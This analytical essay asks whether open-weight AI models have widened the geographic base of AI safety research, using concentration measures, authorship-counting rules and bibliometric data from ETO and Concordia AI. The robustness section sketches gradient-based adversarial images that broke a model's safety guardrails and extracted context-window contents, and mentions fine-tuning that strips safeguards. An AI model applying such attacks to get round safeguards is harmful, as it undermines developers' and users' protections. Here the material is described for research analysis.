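# Have open-weight models widened the geographic base of AI safety research?

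## What open weights allow, and why they might spread safety research

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or goals their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of that research happens in a handful of cities, close to the companies that build the most capable models. Since about 2023, a steady supply of strong open-weight models has given researchers elsewhere models they can study on their own machines, and many writers on AI policy expect participation to widen as a result. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on several steps, any of which could fail, and on facts few people have collected about who publishes what, and from where.

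### Weights, open and closed

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types in. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word well, then trains it further to answer questions and to refuse some of them. The result is a set of files containing the trained weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

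A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. They generally trail the best closed models by a small margin. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

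"Open-weight" is a weaker property than "open source", although people often use the terms interchangeably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as coming with weights, data and code, and classes Qwen and DeepSeek as open weights only. The difference matters a lot for some safety questions. For example, researchers can't trace a model's bad habit to particular training documents without access to those documents. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, found that most of the models people downloaded in 2022 came with some meaningful disclosure about training data, but that by 2025 the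 share had dropped below 40%.

### Which research needs the weights

Plenty of safety research doesn't need weights. In behavioural testing, researchers need only an API account to send a model prompts and study the replies. They might ask it five hundred questions about making poisons and count the refusals. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), which reviews several hundred papers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some researchers may even prefer closed models for prompting, because these tend to be stronger and don't require users to supply the hardware.

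Researchers who use closed models depend on the provider. When a developer retires an old version, nobody can replicate findings based on it. Access can also depend on nationality. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Such an order cannot disable a copy of a model that a researcher has already downloaded.

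Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, which becomes the input to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are the field's basic data. Miller and colleagues describe the work of one team that reverse-engineered the feed-forward layers, a standard component of language models, to show how a prediction develops from layer to layer. The team needed to see what each layer contributed, which isn't possible through an API that returns only the finished text.

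Robustness research asks whether a model keeps behaving as intended under hostile or unusual inputs, or after someone has modified it. Anyone can look for hostile inputs by trial and error. The more powerful methods use gradients. Suppose an attacker wants a model with weights $\theta$ to respond to an image $x$ with a chosen output $y$, and let $L(\theta, x, y)$ measure how far the model's actual output is from $y$. The attacker changes the image in many small steps:

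$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how sensitive $L$ is to each pixel, so every step moves the output a little closer to $y$. Calculating the gradient exactly requires working backwards through all the layers, using the weights. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who used this kind of inside knowledge to craft adversarial images and controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. One image broke the model's safety guardrails, and another extracted information from its context window, the text the model is processing.

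To test what survives when a model is modified, researchers have to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on the Substack newsletter The Counterfactual, summarises an experiment in which researchers filtered material on biological risks out of models' training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant documents, but the models still scored well below unfiltered ones. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. The researchers could not have found either result just by putting a set of questions to the original model.

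Weight-dependent research needs a model's parameters, activations or gradients and cannot be done by prompting alone. The boundary is slightly blurred because some closed developers sell limited fine-tuning through their APIs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several demonstrations of how fine-tuning removes safeguards used such APIs. Still, when Miller and colleagues sorted the ways researchers use language models into eight categories, five were possible only with the weights, two (fine-tuning and the examination of internals) mostly required them, and only prompting did not.

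### Why distance from the laboratories mattered

A hub is a place where leading AI developers and established safety organisations cluster. The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities that hold most of the field's talent.

Before good open-weight models existed, researchers who wanted to look inside a strong model needed its owner's permission, and they usually got it by taking a job with the owner. The researcher David Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that many researchers still feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that for some, work without model access feels less relevant. According to Transformer, this belief is only partly accurate, because access varies within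 the companies and some employees report having little more than academics do.

Computing power was another reason, since industry owns the largest stocks of it. Colleagues and jobs also matter, and may be the hardest factor to change, because open weights don't provide them. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that it wanted a base there to hire staff, work more closely with its US counterpart and have contact with the wider research community. According to an undated planning note from Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, was considering moving into offices very close to the major laboratories.

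### The argument for spread

The case that open weights widen the geographic base of safety research needs four premises, which its supporters seldom spell out:

1. Important safety work needs weights.
2. While developers kept their weights closed, that work stayed near the laboratories.
3. Lack of weights was the barrier that mattered most to outsiders, and free weights remove it.
4. People who gain access do the work where they already live.

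The need for weights is the best supported of these reasons, because so much interpretability and robustness research depends on them. Behavioural testing doesn't require weights, so it could spread to new countries through cheap APIs without open models.

Closed weights only partly kept outsiders from studying the internals of language models. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and Lambert's list of open models for research includes BLOOM and OPT from 2022, so outsiders had models to study well before the current wave of open releases. They lacked models close to the frontier. If much useful work was possible on those weaker models, and people far from the research hubs did not do it, something other than access to weights was holding them back.

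Most of the disagreement is about which barrier mattered most, and the doubters' case depends on the answer. The assumption that researchers will stay where they live gets far less attention than it should. A student in Nairobi or São Paulo who publishes a good interpretability paper on an open model also becomes a strong candidate for a job at a laboratory in San Francisco. Open weights could therefore widen the pool from which the main research hubs recruit without much changing where the research is done.

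### Who expects openness to widen participation

The newest statement of the hopeful view is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and so has a stake in the matter. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights "lower the barriers" to safety research and, separately, that they let communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI and take part in its development. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that openness lets more people study a model and test it for flaws, and that without it low-resource regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI. Tse and colleagues cite Bengio's report as one of their grounds, so the two sources are not independent. Both discuss poorer regions in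 relation to AI development and its benefits in general, and neither presents data on where safety researchers work.

Casper and colleagues count "more widespread research" among the benefits of open weights. Their example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose release enabled independent safety research on a system near the frontier. One of the two works they cite is by Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco. With R1, Goodfire's researchers did not need a developer's permission, which is a real gain, but their work was done no farther from the AI laboratories than before.

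Others base the same view on evidence about who builds and shares software. Özcan and colleagues point to a 2024 surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on GitHub, the code-sharing platform, whose annual report linked the rise indirectly to open AI tools. Kaffee and Longpre use download records from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, to describe a globally distributed ecosystem in which hobbyists, independent researchers and small collectives now have significant influence. Lambert, who helped build OLMo, draws on personal experience to describe building open models as a distinctive career path for someone who had not started out as an AI insider. This evidence makes wider participation plausible, but repackaging a model or contributing code is very different from running a safety research programme. Kaffee and Longpre also warn of a widening gap between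 the rhetoric of openness and actual access.

### Who doubts it

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) examine that gap in *Beyond Release*, which distinguishes release from access. Several of them work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, so this is hardly an outside attack on openness. Release makes a component available, but access to it depends on what they call resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces that people can operate) and utility (such as whether it suits the user's language and purpose). They write that computing resources skew heavily towards industry, and that a large open-weight model may be out of reach for many researchers even though the download is free.

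Tse and colleagues explain that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced criminals because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A safety researcher with a small grant must face the same barrier.

How much this objection weakens the case for spread depends on the size of model the research requires. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied were small enough to run on a single graphics processor or a modest cluster, which many university departments can manage. The objection is therefore strongest for research that has to use the biggest models. Krueger's observation about relevance also matters here, because if the field treats results on small models as second-rate, cheap access to those models lets an outsider publish but perhaps not gain much standing.

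Spreading safety research more widely may also be undesirable. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* favours new hubs, but concedes that concentration may bring such large benefits that anything drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London does net harm. If so, these places will keep attracting people however many open-weight models developers release, and funders will have a reason to encourage this.

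There is little data to settle arguments of this sort. Miller and colleagues found broad agreement that open models benefit research, but little empirical work on how. There is even less research on which regions benefit.

Suppose safety papers that depend on access to model weights have multiplied since 2023. Groups outside the hubs with no earlier record in the field may have taken up this work, led it themselves and kept at it, giving the field new centres. Alternatively, most of the additional papers may come from universities, companies and non-profits that were already strong and find free weights just as convenient as newcomers do. The total number of papers would rise in both cases, and the number of countries with at least one author could too, so neither figure is enough to tell which explanation is right.

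## What would count as a wider geographic base

The number of countries with at least one author is an easy figure to collect, but a field can double it while most of the work stays where it was. Someone who says that AI safety research is spreading could mean any of four things:

- Reach is the number of countries or institutions that produce any work in the field. A single paper from Peru can add one to it.
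- Concentration is how much of the total output the largest producers hold.
- Lead authorship is first or last position on a paper, which gives a rough idea of who did or directed the work.
- A new centre is a group outside the hubs that was not active in the area before, publishes repeatedly, leads its own papers and trains successors.

A list of papers and author addresses is enough to measure reach and concentration. Measuring lead authorship also requires the author order, and identifying a new centre requires following particular people for several years. This may be why claims about spread tend to rest on reach.

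### Reach and concentration

Let $x_i$ be the number of papers from country $i$. Its share of the total is

$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_k x_k}$$

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, and it works equally well for countries:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The index equals 1 when one country writes all the papers and $1/n$ when $n$ countries write equal numbers of them. Because shares are squared, a country with 60% of the papers adds 0.36 to the index, while a country with 1% adds only 0.0001. The inverse, $1/H$, is easier to picture because it is the number of countries with equal output that would produce the same index.

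Here is an invented example. In year one, country A writes 60% of the papers, B writes 25%, and five others write 3% each:

$$H_1 = 0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 5 \times 0.03^2 = 0.427$$

In year two the field produces four times as many papers. A and B keep their shares, and fifteen others, including the original five, have 1% each:

$$H_2 = 0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 15 \times 0.01^2 = 0.424$$

Reach has risen from 7 countries to 17, but $1/H$ has barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.36. If the field produced 100 papers in year one, A's output grew by 180 papers, while the ten new countries produced 40 in total, or four each. Those countries had produced none before, so this is a real change, but it hasn't altered who dominates the field.

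The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, compares every country with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_k x_k}$$

The top line adds up the gaps in output between countries, taking each pair once, and $n$ is the number of countries. $G$ is 0 when all countries publish equally and approaches 1 when a single country publishes everything. In the invented example it rises from 0.61 to 0.75, so the field looks more unequal after ten countries have joined it. That happens because the newcomers have so few papers. But if the analyst includes the same ten countries in year one, with zero papers each, the coefficient falls from 0.84 to 0.75. The general rule for adding countries with no papers is

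$$G_N = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G_n)$$

where $n$ countries contribute and $N$ is the total including the empty ones. The Herfindahl index doesn't have this problem, because zero squared is zero.

The two measures can disagree on real data too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports both for the business ties of 1,204 companies that work on AI models. The Gini coefficient is 0.873, which suggests extreme concentration, but the Herfindahl index is only 0.036, the value that about 28 companies with equal shares of the ties would produce. Most of the companies have few ties, but no single company dominates. The Herfindahl index is the better guide to whether a few hubs hold most of safety research.

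### Who gets the credit for a paper

Calculating a country's share of papers requires a rule for counting papers from several countries. Full counting gives each country on the paper one full credit. Fractional counting divides one credit among them, and Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish four ways of dividing it: equally among the countries, organisations, addresses or authors.

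These rules can give very different results for a single paper, such as *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a study of who writes research on bias in AI. Three of its five authors list only a research centre in Nepal, another lists two institutions in India, and the last author lists both the Nepali centre and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Counting rule | Nepal | India | United States |
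|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fractional, by address | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First author only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Waltman and van Eck accept that full counting can represent participation and fractional counting can represent contribution, so full counting suits measures of reach and fractional counting suits measures of concentration. The choice also favours some countries over others. When Waltman and van Eck switched from full counting to fractional counting by address, using papers from all sciences in 2009 and 2010, England's total fell by 32%, the US total by 16% and China's by 12%. England's fell most because its researchers write a larger share of their papers with co-authors abroad. Full counting will therefore make the UK look larger relative to China than fractional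 counting will.

Among the 25 countries that produce the most papers, it made almost no difference whether credit was divided by author, address or organisation. But Waltman and van Eck warn that results become more sensitive to such choices as more countries are compared. This is a problem here because the new countries that would show a wider base mostly produce few papers, so a single paper like the Nepali one can matter.

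Counts of lead authors can give different results depending on whether they use first or last authorship. Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration*, examined three million papers with authors from more than one country. They sorted countries into four groups by scientific capacity and compared how often each group's researchers held each authorship position with how often they would be expected to. Researchers from the two middle groups were first authors more often than expected but last authors less often. Those from the group with the lowest capacity were first and last authors less often than expected, and middle authors more often.

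In many fields the first author does most of the work and the last author supervises it. A country can therefore supply many first authors while people elsewhere decide what to study. Miao and colleagues also checked a smaller set of papers in which authors had declared their roles. Researchers from the two lower groups of countries had 37% and 46% lower odds of holding a role that set the direction of the work than researchers from the most advanced countries. Counting first and last authors separately is a simple precaution, though neither position means much where authors list themselves alphabetically.

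### What the measures show for AI bias research

Shrestha and colleagues collected 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 or later, by searching databases such as Scopus and IEEE Xplore, following citations and going through the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Bias research is either one part of AI safety research or a neighbouring field, depending on how safety is defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treated FAccT as an ethics venue in their study of 3,555 ethics and safety papers. They found shared concerns, such as transparency, but classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. The bias study is useful for trying out the measures on real papers, but its country shares shouldn't be used as estimates for safety research.

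Shrestha and colleagues found 52 contributing countries. The US had 48.7% of first-authored papers, and the Gini coefficient for those papers was 0.784. Including the 140 or so countries with no papers raises the coefficient to about 0.94. The study's first-author counts for the largest producers give a Herfindahl index of a little over 0.25, which is the concentration you would see if slightly fewer than four countries produced equal shares of the papers.

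| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with first author there | First-authored as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 59% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Italy | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| India | 25 | 20 | 80% |

(Shrestha and colleagues also give the UK total as 70, which would raise its last figure to 67%.)

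India has few papers but supplies the first author on four out of five, a higher proportion than the UK or Germany. This may be a sign of independence or of isolation. Researchers who seldom work with foreigners will lead nearly everything they publish, and Shrestha and colleagues found India poorly represented in international collaborations. Leading a high proportion of papers is therefore encouraging only if the number of papers is also growing.

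Among institutions, leadership in this field is less widely distributed than participation. Shrestha and colleagues conclude the opposite from a Gini coefficient of 0.589 for all authors and 0.387 for first authors only. But the first-author figure covers only 369 of the 703 institutions, because it leaves out the 334 that never supplied a first author. Including those with zero papers, by the rule given earlier, raises the first-author coefficient to about 0.68.

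Country totals also don't show movement within countries. The main hubs are the Bay Area and London, not the whole of the US and the UK. In the study's largest topic, general methods for fairness, the institutions with the most first-authored work were Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, neither of which has its main campus near the Bay Area. A new safety group in Pittsburgh would be outside the hubs but would still raise the US share.

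The study's databases also mostly cover English-language work and over-represent richer countries. The researchers expect broader coverage to change the size of the imbalance without reversing it. They calculated a single concentration coefficient for the whole period, so it cannot show whether the field became wider or narrower as annual output roughly tripled, from 53 papers in 2021 to 156 in 2025.

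### Hard cases

Bibliographic databases generally record the address on a paper, not the author's nationality. If an Argentine researcher publishes a paper during a three-month fellowship in Berkeley, it counts as American unless the researcher also lists a university in Argentina. This is the right way to count where people do the research, but the figures don't show when people from more countries take part.

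Where fellows work after a fellowship matters more. MATS, a research fellowship that runs in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor, has trained 446 fellows in four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If an Argentine fellow stays in California, Argentina has helped to staff an existing hub, but if the fellow returns and starts a group, the fellowship has helped to create a new centre there.

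Local organisations can work towards either outcome. A Buenos Aires group's fundraising appeal on Manifund, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, lists among the group's successes five members placed in full-time safety jobs and twenty in outside fellowships and training programmes. These are good results for those members, and some of them may stay in Argentina. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies "fitting in" as one approach in the region, which means placing southern talent in existing Northern institutions.

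A junior researcher in Nairobi who works remotely on a paper led from London presents almost the opposite problem. The researcher does work outside the hubs, but the paper adds very little beyond reach. Under full counting, Kenya gets credit for a whole paper. If there are eight authors, it gets one eighth under fractional counting by author, and if the researcher is in the middle of the list, it gets nothing under counting by lead author.

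A new centre could still begin with such papers. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026), a study of fifty years of scientific publishing, suggests as one possible interpretation that some countries first built up their research through foreign partnerships and later set their own agendas. One way to check whether this is happening would be to see if the same researcher appears a few years later as last author on a paper with local students.

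Company branches raise a question about who controls the research. Google announced that its subsidiary Google DeepMind was opening a research laboratory in Singapore to work on frontier AI and its Gemini models, with an emphasis on the region's languages and cultures. Google DeepMind is also working there with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, on multilingual safety benchmarks (Google DeepMind, 2026). Safety papers from the laboratory would add to Singapore's total if their authors gave a Singapore address and not just the company's name.

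Such a branch can become a new centre if its staff choose their own problems and some of them go on to teach or start groups locally. Until then, it is better to class it as an extension of an existing producer. It would also be weak evidence for the effect of open weights, since Google's researchers can presumably study the internals of the company's closed models.

Another case is a university group that has studied adversarial learning, the use of inputs designed to fool a model, since well before chatbots, and now tests its attacks on open-weight language models. The group may not have hired anyone or moved to make this switch. Zeng, Shen and colleagues found in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) that researchers change topics more often than they used to.

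Whether the group counts as new depends on how broadly one defines the area. A search for papers on language model safety would identify it as a new entrant, while a search for robustness research would also find its earlier work. It seems right not to count the group as a new centre, because it already had the skills, students and reputation. But a study that ignored such groups would underestimate the effect of open weights, which may well have drawn established researchers in many countries towards safety problems.

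### China: a wider base or a second pole

China is the hardest case because its growth is large enough to change the result. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used fractional counting to track AI research in general. China's share rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the US share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. Only about half of the AI publications in the database have usable affiliations, but the missing data is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

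The geographic base appears to have widened enormously when judged by the countries with the main safety hubs, the US and the UK, whose combined share of AI papers fell from 36% to 15%. But Hung found that concentration among the leading producers, as measured by the Herfindahl index, was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2024 and 2025, mainly because of China's growth. The index doesn't account for which country holds the large share, so dominance by China would produce the same score as equal dominance by the US.

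Between 2000 and 2025, China became the dominant producer of AI research, while the rest of the research became more evenly spread among other producers. Hung's figures cover nine producers without overlap, if the European Union is counted as one. The Herfindahl index for these nine, a measure of concentration, rose slightly from 0.244 to 0.258. Without China, the index for the other eight fell from 0.271 to 0.204, largely because India grew while the US and the European Union lost ground. The share of papers from outside all nine rose from about 14% to 18%.

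Lead authorship gives some support to the view that China is now a base in its own right. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024) estimates who leads international teams across the sciences. In 2010 about 30% of the leaders in collaborations between China and the US worked at Chinese institutions, and by 2019 China had as many leaders as the UK in the teams they shared. China still had many more people in supporting roles than its number of leaders would suggest.

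If the worry is that a few organisations in California and London set the whole agenda for AI safety, research in China widens the base even if it only adds a second independent centre. But open weights are supposed to help people who are far from the companies that build the models, and much of China's research may not be done by such people. A researcher in the same city as DeepSeek or another Chinese developer can have the kind of colleagues and job prospects that drew people to the Bay Area. A Chinese city with leading developers and established safety groups would be a hub under the definition used here.

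For that reason, figures on the spread of safety research should appear both with and without China. Growth in both would be good evidence of a wider base. If only the figures including China grew, it would be more natural to say that the field had gained a second center, in China.

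## Where AI safety papers come from

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory publishes the broadest count of AI safety papers by country. The count covers the whole field, including work on closed models and work that involves no language model, so it provides a baseline for the narrower question about open weights. Between 2019 and 2024, the US produced far more of these papers than any other country, but output grew faster in each of the other nine countries in the top ten.

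### Selecting papers and assigning countries

ETO draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. One statistical model identifies the articles about AI, and another identifies which of those concern safety. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, staff began building the safety model by writing a definition of safety that includes robustness, misspecification (giving a system a goal that doesn't match what its designers want), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. They then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each fit the definition. Finally, they wrote 83 rules of thumb, most based on particular words or dates, and used them to generate rough labels for training the model.

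When staff checked the model against their own judgements, its precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%. In other words, about 27 of every 100 papers it flags don't fit the definition, and it misses about 20 of every 100 that do. These errors partly cancel out in the total:

$$\text{true number} \approx \text{flagged} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \text{flagged} \times 0.92$$

Country shares are less reliable, because false positives inflate the share of a country whose researchers write many borderline papers. People also find borderline papers hard to judge. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time.

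The definition is very broad. *The state of global AI safety research*, which announced ETO's first results, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent topics, as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The list of companies with the most safety papers includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, with 93 papers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. They may be absent partly because the corpus covers journals, preprint servers and similar venues, so it would miss research that a company posts only on its own blog. Only a fraction of the papers are about keeping very capable systems under human control, which is what some readers mean by AI safety.

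ETO's Research Almanac, the online tool that presents the figures, uses full counting and includes only papers with an English title or abstract, according to its *Documentation*. The language requirement leaves out an unknown but probably large amount of Chinese work.

ETO takes the country from the author's organisation, which it looks up in a registry where it can. It also tries to merge variants such as "Google UK" and "Google Research" into a single organisation. A paper by Google staff in London may therefore count as American, which would understate output from one of the two main hubs.

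### The leading countries and institutions

The table below combines ETO's figures for 2019–2024. "Highly cited" papers are the 10% with the most citations in each year. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of each country's papers that are highly cited.

| Country | Papers | Share of total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper | Highly cited papers | Share of highly cited | Highly cited as a share of own papers |
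|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
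| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 | – | – | – |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | 165 | 3% | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | 99 | 2% | – |

(A dash means that the country was outside the top ten on that measure.)

China and the US have almost the same share of highly cited papers (last column), although China's average citations are much lower. China's average is probably lower because its output grew so quickly that its papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. The highly cited share is less affected by age because it compares papers only with others from the same year. A few extremely popular American papers could also raise the US average. These explanations fit India's low average less well, because fewer than one in twenty of its papers are highly cited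 even when compared with papers from the same year.

Singapore isn't among the ten largest producers, so it can't have published more than Japan's 931 papers. Its 165 highly cited papers are at least 17.7% of its output, a rate that only Australia in the table clearly matches. But these papers come from a small number of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University alone has authors on 75 of them. Full counting also gives Singapore whole credit for papers its researchers wrote with partners in China or the US, so the figure partly reflects international collaboration.

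Carnegie Mellon University has the most papers of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452), Stanford (445) and the University of California, Berkeley (412). Tsinghua has the most highly cited papers, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. The ten largest institutions together account for at most 8% of all papers and about 17% of the highly cited ones.

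This distribution is very different from the one people in the safety community usually describe. No London institution is in the top ten, and Stanford and Berkeley are on at most 857 of the 11,829 American papers. When safety includes fairness and explainability, the field looks much like academic computer science, which has always had strong departments in many cities.

### What growth from a small base shows

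India's output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, to nearly sixteen times its earlier level. An increase from two papers to thirty-two would be an even higher rate, so the percentage doesn't show whether the growth was large enough to matter.

The totals and growth rates together allow a rough estimate of yearly output. Suppose that a country's output multiplies by the same factor $g$ every year, that its total over the six years is $T$, and that its growth from first year to last is $G$ (0.66 for the US). Then

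$$g = (1+G)^{1/5}, \qquad x_{2019} = T\,\frac{g-1}{g^6-1}$$

On this assumption, US output rose from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, China's from 460 to 2,130, and India's from 65 to 1,025. India's output grew 22 times as fast as that of the US in percentage terms, but annual output rose by a similar number of papers in both countries, and by about two-thirds more in China. If output instead grew by the same number of papers each year, India's increase would be only about 680, while the US increase would barely change.

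So India's paper count has grown, as well as its share. The increase of several hundred papers a year is larger than the UK's whole output under either assumption. Many more people at Indian institutions are now named on work that the model classes as safety research. But full counting doesn't show whether they led that work, and the figures don't distinguish a few prolific departments from hundreds of researchers who each wrote one paper. India's low citation rate suggests that the new papers have had little influence so far, at least on researchers whose citations the databases record.

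The growth rates will probably change. ETO warns that data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete because its sources take time to add papers. If the sources add papers from some countries later than others, the gaps between countries' growth rates will change too.

### An American decline that is mostly an illusion

ETO has released three sets of figures, each covering six years and starting a year later than the last. Side by side, they seem to show a collapse in the American position.

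| Period | Papers | US, all papers | China, all papers | Europe, all papers | US, highly cited | China, highly cited | Europe, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | – | 30% | 16% | – |

(The last total is worked out from the country counts and their rounded shares.)

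The US share of highly cited papers appears to fall from 58% to 30% between one six-year period and the next. Neighbouring periods have five years in common, so a real drop of this size would require something extraordinary in the two years they don't share.

The number of American papers also fell when it should have risen. It was roughly 13,500 in the second release (30% of about 45,000) and 11,829 in the third. Between those releases, the period covered lost 2018 and gained 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so 2024 should contain many more papers than 2018. Much of the drop in the total must therefore come from changes to the records of earlier years.

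ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO replaced most of the affiliation data supplied by its sources with the results of its own system for identifying organisations. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the corpus and corrected others, and ETO warned that some publication counts had gone down as a result. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the removal is unlikely to explain a fall confined mainly to one country. The change log for the corpus doesn't mention any new definition of safety.

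Missing affiliations are a further problem because ETO keeps papers without a known country in the total but may not be able to count them for any country. Every country's share would then fall as such papers became more common. The ten leading countries together account for at most about 57% of the 2019–2024 total, and less if they wrote any papers jointly. Other countries could account for the remaining 43% only if at least 25 of them each produced nearly as many papers as Japan. It is much more likely that a large part of that 43% has no recorded country.

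The earlier releases suggest the same thing. Between the first and second, the US share of highly cited papers fell by 14 percentage points, while China's fell by two and Europe's rose by two. The lost share went either to the rest of the world or to no country. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which announced the second release, said only that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors" and that this might not be meaningful. That is hard to reconcile with the published figures unless ETO recalculated the old ones before comparing.

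Dividing the US figure by China's avoids the problem of missing countries, because the total cancels out. For all papers, this ratio falls from about 3.3 in the first release to 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third. The growth rates in the latest release imply ratios of about 2.6 and 2.1 for the two earlier periods, so the American lead over China has narrowed, but by less than comparing the three releases suggests. Those growth rates are much better evidence of the narrowing than the change from 58% to 30%.

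### Chinese papers on frontier models

A separate count from Concordia AI covers only China and uses a much narrower definition. It includes only papers that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and study frontier AI, which mainly means large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. Concordia AI acknowledged that this definition excludes many relevant papers on smaller models, and gave this as one reason it found so little interpretability research. The exclusion makes the count less useful for assessing the effect of open weights, since small models are the ones university researchers can most easily run.

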